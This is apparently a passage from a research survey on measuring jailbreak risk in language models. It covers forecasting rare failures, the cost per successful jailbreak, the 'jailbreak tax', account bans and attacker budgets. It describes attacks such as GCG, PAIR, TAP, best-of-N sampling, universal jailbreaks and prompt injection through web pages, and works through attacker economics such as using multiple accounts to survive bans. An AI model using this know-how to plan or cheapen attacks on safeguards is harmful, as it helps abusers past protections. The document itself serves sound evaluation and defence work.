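The total risk from a million users can be high even if no single request is likely to cause a failure. For deployments of up to 500,000 requests, the average error in estimating this risk was 1.3 orders of magnitude with the Gumbel method and 2.5 with the bell curve.

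A smaller but more realistic experiment sampled 100 or 500 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each of 10,000 requests and checked whether each response contained a key piece of information. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 0.5 75% of the time. Importance sampling could reduce the number of samples this kind of experiment needs.

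The largest extrapolation in these experiments was from 100 requests to 90,000, a factor of 900. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of requests, because the line on a logarithmic graph would only be a little longer. Encouragingly, forecasts from 1,000 test requests had not much more error at 90,000 requests than at 10,000. But forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

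*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains how the forecast can go wrong. The line may bend beyond the range of the test, or the deployment may contain a rare kind of request that the test lacks. In one of the paper's experiments, 0.32% of the prompts came from an optimized attack. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none and the deployment contains some, the forecast reflects only the ordinary prompts and is too low.

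They found the same bias with real prompts. When they used chatbot prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models, in one example by 1.8 orders of magnitude. They propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the experiment with optimized attacks. They have tried this only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

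### Attackers who adapt

All of these bounds and forecasts assume that future requests resemble the tested ones, but attackers have good reason to send different ones. Jones and colleagues say that their attackers don't adapt and that they didn't study changes in the mix of requests. Broadwater keeps the prompts fixed so that results can be compared between models.

Even a small change in wording can make a forecast useless. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request, none designed to defeat the target model's refusals. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated p rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most effective rewording. This is one of the more extreme cases, and the highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but rewording often changed p by several orders of magnitude. A tester who saw no failures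 in 10,000 attempts with the original wording would have learned almost nothing about the reworded request.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested how a change in the mix of prompts affects the forecast. Its squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when they fitted it only to the mildest kind of attack and used it to predict the results of stronger ones. They also proved that two sets of prompts can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

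A forecast based on ordinary use can therefore hold for ordinary users, but there is no good reason to expect it to hold for an attacker who adapts. A tester needs data from attacks. SABER and the trap model do extrapolate from attack data, but only for attacks that generate every attempt in the same way, and only as far as the hardest requests in the test set allow. (Biroli calls this limit the resolution budget, and sets it at 1 divided by the smallest p in the set.)

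The rule of three can still work against an adaptive attacker if the tester counts whole campaigns instead of attempts. Suppose 30 red teams each get 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen request, adapt however they like, and all fail. If the teams worked independently, the chance that another team of the same kind would succeed is below about 10%. The 30,000 attempts don't make the bound tighter, because attempts within a campaign depend on each other.

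Each unsuccessful campaign is also a censored observation of T. Davidov and colleagues' method could in principle use these observations, since it allows any dependence between attempts at the same prompt. The attackers in the test would have to resemble those the model will face later. Failed campaigns with existing kinds of attack, however many there are, put no limit on how often a new kind will work.

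## What does a successful jailbreak cost the attacker?

If each attempt at some request has a probability p = 0.001 of succeeding, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average to get one success. That costs $1 at a tenth of a cent per attempt and $10,000 at $10 per attempt. The success rate is the same in both cases, but far fewer people could afford the $10,000 attack.

Expected cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If attempts at one request are independent, cost c on average, and each have probability p of success, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is c/p.

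The average c must include failed attempts. Providers charge for each token a model writes, and a refusal is usually short. Suppose a refusal costs $0.001, a full answer costs $0.02, and p is 1%. On average, the attacker pays for 99 refusals and one answer, about $0.12. Pricing all 100 attempts as full answers would overestimate this at $2.

Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, proposed the metric in December 2025. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from its own tests.

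| Task | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

In these tests the model tried to do the task and usually failed, so they measure capability rather than refusal. Failed runs cost more than successful ones because a model stops when it reaches the goal and otherwise continues to a fixed limit. The argument still applies to jailbreaks. A 1.7% success rate makes a model seem unable to do the task, but many criminals could pay $224.

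An attacker can't count on paying the average. For the first task, 41 runs ($156) give an even chance of at least one success, but a 95% chance takes 175 runs ($667). The averages are also uncertain when they come from few successes. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If the second figure came from that result, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

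If no attempt succeeds, the estimated cost is infinite, so Irregular recommends reporting how much the tester spent before giving up. The rule of three converts that amount into a lower bound on the expected cost, c/p. After n failures, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, so c/p is above about cn/3, which is a third of the money spent. If a tester spends $10,000 without a success, the lower bound is about $3,300, but if they stop after $2, it is only about 67 cents.

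Irregular names four limits of the metric. Attackers may pay more or less than the tester did, depending on how good their tools are. Prices fall, and a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so testers should report token counts as well as dollars. Test environments often lack the defenses of live systems. Finally, cost matters less when a failed attempt has serious consequences, such as detection or the loss of the only way in. The metric therefore suits attackers who can retry freely and is less useful for jailbreaks when the provider bans accounts.

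Cost per success also depends on how long each run may last. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, found that the cost per success falls and then rises as the limit on each run increases. Suppose that runs of up to 100 steps cost $1 and succeed 0.2% of the time, runs of up to 500 steps cost $4 and succeed 5% of the time, and runs of up to 2,000 steps cost $12 and succeed 6% of the time. The cost per success would be $500, $80 and $200 respectively, so a tester who tried only the shortest runs would overestimate the attacker's cost about sixfold. An attacker using a jailbreak that takes several rounds must also choose between continuing and starting again, so a tester should calculate the cost per success at several limits and look for the lowest.

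### What an average over requests hides

For a whole test set, the number of attempts per success depends on how the tester collects the attempts. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, where the average p is 9.1%, a tester who makes equally many attempts at every request and counts every success will find one success per 11 attempts on average. Most of those successes are repeats on the easiest requests. The median request has a p of about 3.8%, so breaking it takes about 26 attempts on average.

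The tester could instead work out 1/p for each request and average the results. In the beta-binomial model, that average is

∫ (1/p) f(p) dp = (α + β − 1)/(α − 1)

but only if α is above 1. Near zero, f(p)/p is proportional to p^(α−2), and when α is 1 or less the area under that curve is infinite. With α = 0.4, the mean number of attempts per request is therefore infinite, even though every request has a finite cost. This isn't a quirk of the example. For the two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini that Feng and colleagues compared, the fitted α was 0.16 and 0.37.

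The mean over a real test set is finite as long as every p is above zero, so the problem is easy to miss. But the mean keeps growing as the tester adds requests, because a larger set contains harder ones. In a set of 100 requests from the example distribution, the hardest typically takes around 500,000 attempts, which alone adds 5,000 to the mean. In a set of 1,000, the hardest takes around 160 million and adds 160,000.

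A published average success rate gives only the first of these numbers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports, for 54 models, the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Dividing 1 by these rates gives about 18 and 71 attempts per success. These figures apply to an attacker who spreads attempts evenly and accepts any success. Someone who wants the answer to one particular request may need far fewer or far more attempts.

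### Caps and quantiles

Capping the attempts is one way to get a finite and useful number. Suppose an attacker takes the requests in the example in turn and tries each one until an attempt succeeds or N have failed.

| Cap, N | Requests broken | Average attempts per request | Attempts per broken request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 41% | 7.6 | 19 |
| 100 | 74% | 40 | 54 |
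| 1,000 | 89% | 172 | 193 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 702 | 733 |

Every figure in the last column is a correct expected cost per success for the same model and attack. The cost rises with the cap because the attacker spends more on hard requests. Anyone who reports a cost over many requests also has to report the cap and the share of requests broken, because otherwise an attack can appear to cost less simply by giving up early.

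The cap can also come from the price of an alternative. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) measure the cost of a correct answer to an ordinary question as c/p. This ratio is infinite for questions that a model never answers correctly, so they assume that the user would then hire a human expert, and they count whichever option is cheaper to keep the average finite. For a jailbreak, the alternative might be a corrupt specialist, a literature search, or another model with weaker safeguards.

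Suppose an attempt costs $0.10 and the alternative costs $100. An attacker who knows every p in advance and always takes the cheaper option pays an average of about $19 per request in the example. If the alternative costs $1,000, the average is about $79.

A real attacker doesn't know p, so they will waste some money on requests that turn out to be too hard. After j failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0.4/(4.4 + j). A success avoids the $100 alternative, so another $0.10 attempt is worthwhile only while that chance is above one in 1,000. The attacker should therefore switch to the alternative after about 396 failures. This strategy costs $25 per request on average.

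Quantiles avoid the need for a cap. They give the cost that a stated share of the requests stay below.

| Share of requests | Expected attempts per success, at most |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 8 |
| 50% | 26 |
| 75% | 160 |
| 90% | 1,600 |
| 99% | 500,000 |

The median is the same whether the hardest request needs a million attempts or can't be broken at all. A tester can also read a similar quantile from the ASR@k curve without estimating any p. In the example, the curve passes 50% at 18 attempts, which is lower than 26 because attackers often get lucky early, as with any geometric distribution. If a test stops when 74% of requests are broken, the tester can still report the median, but the 90% figure is censored, so only a lower bound is available.

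### Computation or calls?

So far c has been the same for every attempt. But attacks vary widely in how much computation they do before each call to the target model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures computation in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL operations, and working backward through the model to find how to improve the prompt takes about twice as many. The total includes operations for the target model, any model that helps write the prompts, and the judge.

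They then plot a risk-compute curve, with one point for each limit on the number of steps, up to ten. The horizontal axis shows the average computation used per request, and the vertical axis shows the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. An attack stops at its first success, so easy requests add little to the average. "Compute to 50% risk" is the computation at which the curve first reaches one half, and is infinite if it never does.

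This is a quantile of the kind just described, except that it gives the average effort per request, including the half of requests that didn't break. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, an attacker limited to 18 attempts per request makes 12 on average, or about 24 per broken request.

They tested ten open models with three attacks on 200 HarmBench requests. GCG optimizes the prompt using the target model's gradients, PAIR has another language model rewrite it, and JailBroken picks from eight fixed templates. The table shows the compute needed to reach 50% risk for six of the models, in trillions of operations.

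| Target model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | never | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training (SafeRL) | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after fine-tuning on examples | never | never | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

The extra safety training raised the cost of breaking Qwen3 4B with PAIR and JailBroken but lowered it with GCG, whose success rate within ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used attacks in natural language, which GCG's strings don't resemble. In Tulu 3, the later stages of training halved the cost of the template attack. Within the SafeRL model, the cost varied by a factor of about five between harm categories and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime.

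Larger models look much more robust on this scale, largely because they need more computation to process each token. With GCG, jailbreaking the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 took 20 times as much computation as jailbreaking the 0.5-billion-parameter version. The larger model needs about 15 times as much computation per token, so the number of steps must have grown far less than 20-fold.

The absolute figures are doubtful too. The paper's formula implies that one call to its 8-billion-parameter judge, reading about 2,000 tokens, takes about 32 trillion operations. The totals in the table should include at least one such call per request, yet some are below 10 trillion. Comparisons between models under the same attack are probably more reliable than the totals.

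An infinite score, or "never", also leaves out some information. GCG and PAIR both get this score on the fine-tuned Tulu 3, even though GCG broke 31% of the requests within ten steps and PAIR broke 42%, at much lower cost.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, object that outsiders can't count these operations for a closed model, because its size is secret. They also argue that different kinds of operations aren't interchangeable, because an attacker can do unlimited work unnoticed on a private computer, while every call to the target model uses up a quota and risks detection. Their protocol therefore gives every attack the same number of target calls and counts calls to helper models separately.

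On 200 HarmBench requests with Llama-3.1-8B as the target model, TAP did better than best-of-N sampling with few calls, but worse with more. TAP is a version of PAIR that explores several lines of rewriting at once.

| | TAP | Best-of-N sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests broken within 5 calls | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| Requests broken within 100 calls | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| Average calls per request, capped at 100 | 16.2 | 27.4 |
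| Calls per broken request | 18 | 29 |

The last row is the third row divided by the second. Even with a budget of 100 calls, TAP still needs fewer calls per broken request, although best-of-N sampling breaks more requests. Part of best-of-N's late gain may be false alarms, because an automated judge ended each attack at the first response it flagged. Best-of-N also doesn't overtake TAP on every target model. On GPT-4o, TAP broke 85.0% of requests within 100 calls, against 54.5% for best-of-N.

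Counting only calls to the target model can favor attacks that rely heavily on other models. ReNeLLM, which uses a helper model to rewrite requests, succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average across five target models, with only 3.9 target calls per request, but it made many calls to its helper. He et al. found no attack using a helper model that was efficient in both kinds of call. A call with a very long prompt also counts the same as one with a single sentence, though the provider charges much more for it.

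The unit should depend on what limits the attacker. Computation makes sense for an open model running on the attacker's own hardware. For a closed model, calls to the target model and dollars spent are easier to measure and closer to the real constraint.

### Spending on better prompts or more responses

An attacker with a fixed amount of computation can use it to improve the prompt or to draw more responses to the prompts already found. Many tests of optimized attacks use nearly all of it to improve the prompt and almost none to draw more responses. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that generating the one final response in a standard GCG test takes less than 0.01% of the computation.

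They found that one optimization step takes between 35 times (for PAIR) and 392 times (for a variant of GCG) as much compute as generating one more 256-token response. For GCG itself, the ratio was 92. Combining that ratio with their success rates for GCG on Llama 3.1 8B gives a rough estimate of the compute needed per broken request, in units of one response.

| Optimization steps | Responses | Total cost | Requests broken | Cost per broken request |
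| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1 | 23,001 | 37% | 62,000 |
| 250 | 50 | 23,050 | 79% | 29,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 461 | 22% | 2,100 |
| 5 | 50 | 510 | 46% | 1,100 |

A tester who ran the standard version would report that breaking a request takes 62,000 units. With five steps and 50 responses, the attack breaks more requests and uses less than a fiftieth as many units for each one. Across attacks and models, Beyer and colleagues found that drawing more responses could cut the computation needed for a given success rate by a factor of up to 100. A test therefore gives an upper bound on the computation an attacker needs, and the true figure may be far lower if the tester didn't look for a more efficient way to divide the computation between steps and responses.

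The attack that takes the least compute per success isn't necessarily the most dangerous. It uses five optimization steps and 50 responses, and it fails on 54% of the requests. An attacker who wants an answer to one of those requests has to run more optimization steps.

Drawing more responses can also change which model looks safer. With 250 steps and one response, GCG jailbroke Gemma 3 1B on 20% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B on 37%. With 50 responses, it succeeded on 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. When comparing models at equal computation, the researchers first divided each model's computation by its number of parameters, so that a small model wouldn't look weak just because it takes less computation to run.

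Some of the gain from 50 responses is probably judge error. The judge was a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, a type whose flags were correct only 22% of the time in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues. False alarms make attacks appear to take less effort in the same way that they raise ASR@k.

### Paying once for many requests

Cost per request is the wrong measure for an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works across many requests in a harmful category. Finding it may be expensive, but the attacker pays for that only once. If the search costs F and the attacker then gets answers to m requests, each answer costs

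F/m + c/p

With F = $100, c = $0.05 and p = 0.8, the first answer costs about $100, while 1,000 answers cost an average of about $0.16 each.

Timm and colleagues estimated F for four leading models in July 2026. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the test requests in one area, such as chemical weapons. Their formula multiplies the price of an attempt by the number of attempts needed to test each candidate technique and the number of candidates an attacker must test before one passes.

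The estimates were between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 in four of the five areas, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures assume an attacker who gives each candidate a short trial and drops the unpromising ones. An attacker who tested every candidate in full would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any area, or for Grok and Gemini in biology. For each of these cases, they use the rule of three to give a lower bound of $14,200 on the attacker's cost. Under their formula, the bound should depend on the price of an attempt and on whether the attacker uses short trials, but they report the same figure for all four models and both kinds of attacker. It therefore looks more like a common cutoff than a measurement of any one model.

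Judge error may also have raised the estimates. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 24% of successes overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a random third of the successes, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67% and fail the 75% test. The missing results for biology are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Passing is still possible, since an expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the earlier Grok 4.3.

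Timm and colleagues warn that their figures assume an attacker who has their tools, so the dollar amounts are more useful for comparing models than for estimating actual costs. The comparison also matters to developers with stronger safeguards, because if two models can provide the same dangerous chemistry information, an attacker can use the one that costs $102 to break. Safeguards that would cost $14,200 to defeat still keep the other model from helping, but they don't make the information more expensive to get until the cheaper model becomes harder to break.

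### Is the answer any good?

A jailbroken model may give a wrong answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how often this happens. Checking instructions for a weapon is difficult and dangerous, so they used harmless questions with known answers, mainly school math and multiple-choice biology. They instructed or trained models to refuse these questions, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and compared the accuracy with that of the original model. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

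tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

Accuracy when jailbroken covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't count as wrong answers.

Some attacks, such as filling the prompt with examples of answered questions, had almost no tax. PAIR had the highest, cutting Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school math by 91%, from about 94% to 8%. Jailbreaks with similar success rates often had very different taxes. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reworded math problems to sound harmful so that the model's own safety training would lead it to refuse them. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

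If u is the chance that a successful response is correct, the cost per usable answer is c/(pu). Suppose a success costs $2. At 94% accuracy, a correct answer costs $2.13, but at 8% it costs about $24. An attack that looks cheap per success can therefore be expensive per usable answer. (If the judge already rejects useless responses, part of the tax is included in p, and the tester shouldn't count it twice.)

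This assumes that the attacker can recognize a correct answer for free. That may be true of a computer program that either runs or doesn't, but an amateur can't easily tell whether a chemical procedure is right. If checking an answer costs v, the total becomes

(c/p + v)/u

With v = $50, a correct answer costs about $55 at 94% accuracy and more than $600 at 8%. The jailbreak itself accounts for little of either cost.

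More recent evidence suggests that the tax shrinks as models improve, although Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five biology and science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. These losses raise the cost per usable answer by about 49% and 8%, respectively. One reason for the difference is that many of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, which weaker models often fail to decode.

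Differences in method would also make the tax look smaller in the second study. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a careful attacker might. Their jailbreaks also put the question into a fixed template, whereas PAIR and TAP rewrite the prompt and can lose or distort details even when told not to change the question.

The tax is still larger on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

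Two correct answers can also differ greatly in how much harm they make possible. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modeled on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by the capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works, and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Cost per success partly reflects ease of use but doesn't reflect the capability gained. For example, a jailbreak that yields a convincing phishing email for $100 has the same cost per success as one that yields a working weapon design for $100.

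## How many attempts can an attacker realistically make?

Researchers have tested attacks with one to 10,000 attempts per request. ASR@k describes a real danger only if an attacker can make k attempts, which depends on who they are and how they access the model. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it for as long as they like, but a chatbot user may lose their account after a few tries.

### What limits attempts

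Money rarely limits how many attempts an attacker can make. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of large-scale harm low. The paper considers a novice attacker with less than $30,000. At ten cents an attempt, $30,000 would pay for 300,000 attempts.

Time is a tighter limit. An attacker who types one prompt a minute for eight hours a day will make about 6,700 attempts in two weeks. Software can send prompts much faster, but hosted services set quotas and rate limits. If a service accepted 100 messages a day, 10,000 attempts would take 100 days.

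Providers may also respond to repeated harmful requests with warnings, restricted access or a suspended account, according to He and colleagues. Enforcement has varied between services. *MasterKey* (2023) sent 68,000 queries to four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard, but couldn't run large tests on Ernie, a Chinese chatbot, because the service suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks.

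An attacker also needs good prompts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which is about copying a model by collecting its responses, treats the supply of suitable prompts as a separate limit from the number of queries, because such prompts are expensive to produce in bulk.

Skill makes each attempt count for more. In the first round of their test, Timm and colleagues tried every candidate technique on 40 requests. Among 1,000 randomly assembled techniques, 63 turned out to be universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, or one for every 635 first-round trials. One experienced tester assembled another 500, and 385 of those were universal, or one for every 52 trials. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were one in about 2,200 and one in 87. (Confirming that a technique was universal took about another hundred trials.)

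Finally, the attacker has to recognize a correct answer. Anyone who automates thousands of attempts needs a judge, just as a tester does. Suppose p is 0.1% and the attacker's software wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts as successes. A thousand attempts will produce about one real answer and ten false alarms. A novice who can't tell them apart may have to try them out, and Clymer and colleagues point out that acting on wrong information wastes time. On average, the novice would try five false answers before the real one. If each mistake took three days to discover, the novice would lose more than two weeks.

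### A simple model of bans

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and triggers a ban with probability q, independently of each other and of earlier attempts. An attempt that does neither, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q), leaves the attacker where they started. The chance S of succeeding before a ban is therefore

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

which gives

S = p / (p + q − pq)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of getting the attacker banned, an attacker who plans to stop after ten attempts has about an 8% chance of success. Planning 100 attempts raises that to about 17%, but planning a million barely raises it further, because the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded or been banned within the first 100. Without bans, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time.

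The table keeps p at 1% and varies q. The last column assumes that the attacker has five accounts and that the provider detects each one independently, so the chance that at least one account succeeds is 1 − (1 − S)^5.

| Ban probability per attempt, q | Average attempts until a ban | Success, one account | Success, five accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% | practically 100% |
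| 1% | 100 | 50% | 97% |
| 5% | 20 | 17% | 60% |
| 20% | 5 | 5% | 22% |

If the provider recognizes that the five accounts belong together and bans them all at once, the attacker is back to the one-account figure.

In this model, an attempt can succeed even if it triggers the ban. If the filter that triggers the ban also withholds the answer, the overall chance of success falls from 17% to 16%. A constant q is also unrealistic, since providers may warn users before banning them, but this matters little if the average number of attempts until a ban is right. If the ban always came on the 20th attempt, the chance would be 18%. Delays matter more, because an attacker can use a whole day's quota before the ban takes effect if the provider reviews accounts only once a day.

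The formula also applies to only one request at a time. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, with q at 5% and a new account for each request, the attacker succeeds on about 44% of requests, the same rate as with 12 attempts per request and no bans. Putting the average p of 9.1% into the formula would overstate this rate at 67%.

The 5% figure is illustrative. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, which makes the results noisier. In their main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty instead. A second team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and this sets the size of the penalty. For example, if a red-teamer spends 20 hours finding a jailbreak and would have lost four accounts, at six hours each, the total is 44 hours.

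Clymer and colleagues then ask whether the extra time would put attackers off. Suppose a harmful project needs 30 answers, and a novice can use three a day. With an unprotected model, the project takes ten days. If getting past the safeguards adds 20 days, the project takes 30, and some novices will give up before then. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate how long novices are willing to persist. They describe their own model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

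Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, the nonprofit where Timm and colleagues ran their tests. In a 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*), he calls account bans weak for now and favors requiring a minimum deposit for each account. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (p) and a 5% chance of getting the account banned (q), an attacker makes 100 attempts and loses five accounts per success, on average. At five cents each, the attempts cost $5. If each ban also forfeited a $100 deposit, the attacker would lose another $500.

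### How long it takes to find a universal jailbreak

Bans do much less to stop an attacker who already has a reliable technique. If each attempt has a p = 80% chance of success and a q = 5% chance of leading to a ban, an account has a 99% chance of getting at least one answer and gets 16 on average before it is banned. With p = 1%, the average is 0.2. The main obstacle for an attacker with a reliable technique was finding it, and some testers measure how long that takes an expert.

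The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. By then the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For requests related to biological weapons, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak another released six months later.

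Part of that increase comes from comparing two different tasks. The 10 minutes went into finding and applying a technique that was already public, while the 7 hours included developing a new one. The shorter time leaves out the work of discovering the public technique, and anyone who obtained the finished jailbreak for the later model might need only minutes to use it. The later model is still clearly harder to attack, because the institute's experts had to develop a new technique.

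The time also varies widely between kinds of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies called time a rough metric. It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts.

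By mid-2026, breaking the best-defended models seemed to take even longer. Gleave said a determined expert would need weeks to break models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That estimate comes from a different team, so it doesn't extend the UK AI Security Institute's series. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 the institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

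Search time and ASR@k measure different things because an attacker can reuse a technique after finding it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, getting answers to 50 requests by repeating each one takes about 5,000 attempts. With a universal jailbreak that works 80% of the time, it takes about 63 attempts, not counting the search for the jailbreak.

A model can withstand repeated plain requests but still be vulnerable to jailbreak techniques. When Timm and colleagues sent 360 plain requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro ten times each, only one request succeeded. Yet 18 of their 1,000 randomly assembled techniques were universal jailbreaks for the same model. A tester who only repeated plain requests would have missed this weakness.

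An attacker can reuse a jailbreak only until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its safeguards every 24 hours. If every jailbreak stopped working within a day, a novice who could use three answers a day would get three answers from each one. The novice would then have to repeat the seven-hour search for every three answers, which is more than two hours of searching per answer.

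### Five kinds of attacker

The table gives a rough k for each kind of attacker. Only the figure for downloaded weights is based on attempts people have made at that scale.

| Attacker | Attempts per request, k | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casual user | about 10 | testers' assumption |
| Persistent individual on a hosted service | tens | budgets in research papers |
| Organized group with many accounts | unknown | any number would be a guess |
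| Anyone running downloaded weights | 10,000 or more | experiments |
| Prompt injector | 1 per agent | definition of the case; number of agents unknown |

Timm and colleagues chose ten attempts to represent someone who naively repeats a question until the model answers. They sent 360 requests about weapons and cyberattacks to four models with no jailbreak, and 17 of the 1,440 request-model pairs succeeded at least once, 15 of them on Grok 4.5. Half of the requests openly stated a harmful purpose, and none of these succeeded. On Claude Fable 5, the provider's system blocked every request before the model wrote anything. Casual users probably succeed more often with less dangerous requests, which developers guard against less heavily.

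The attempt budgets researchers usually test are plausible for a persistent individual, but they aren't based on observations of attackers. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) tests attacks with 5 to 40 calls to the target model, and *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) compares budgets of 10, 20 and 50 attempts, among others. If q were 5%, an account would last 20 attempts on average, which is in the same range, but if q were 0.1%, the average would be 1,000.

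The same person may also try several companies' models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others until they give up, attract attention or find one that answers. If an attacker had an independent 17% chance of success on each of four services before being banned, their chance of succeeding on at least one would be about 52%. A k measured on one model therefore understates how many attempts a persistent person makes.

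An organized group can divide the attempts among its members, but sharing a technique probably helps it more. According to the *Cognitive Revolution* interview, Cambridge researchers found that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members across its cells to jailbreak models. Timm and colleagues ran about 60,000 first-round trials on each model, mostly within a single week, which gives some idea of what a funded team can do. Because they were researchers, their test doesn't show how many attempts a provider would allow a criminal group.

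When an attacker runs a model from downloaded weights, no provider counts attempts or bans anyone. Angell and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per request on open models, and an attacker with enough hardware could make more. But k may be the wrong measure for these models, because the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove a downloaded model's trained refusals. Gleave said that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a new open-weight model.

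A prompt injector hides an attack in material that many AI agents read, such as a web page. Each agent may read it only once, so ASR@1 is the right measure of any one user's risk. But the number of agents matters to the attacker. If p is 0.1% and 100,000 agents read the page, the attack will succeed on about 100 of them. Irregular describes a similar pattern in ordinary cyberattacks, where someone who can try many targets needs to succeed only occasionally.

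The agents' results may not be independent, though. If the attack works on 0.1% of agent configurations and all 100,000 agents share one configuration, it has a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding on every agent and otherwise fails on all of them. The expected number of successes is 100 whether or not the results are independent, so a tester needs to try the attack on many configurations to know which risk the users face.

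### Large k or small k?

Feng and colleagues, among others, favor a large k because attackers can automate their attempts and because the attack that looks most dangerous in a small test may not be. The attempts stored from a large-k test can also be used to calculate ASR@k for every smaller k.

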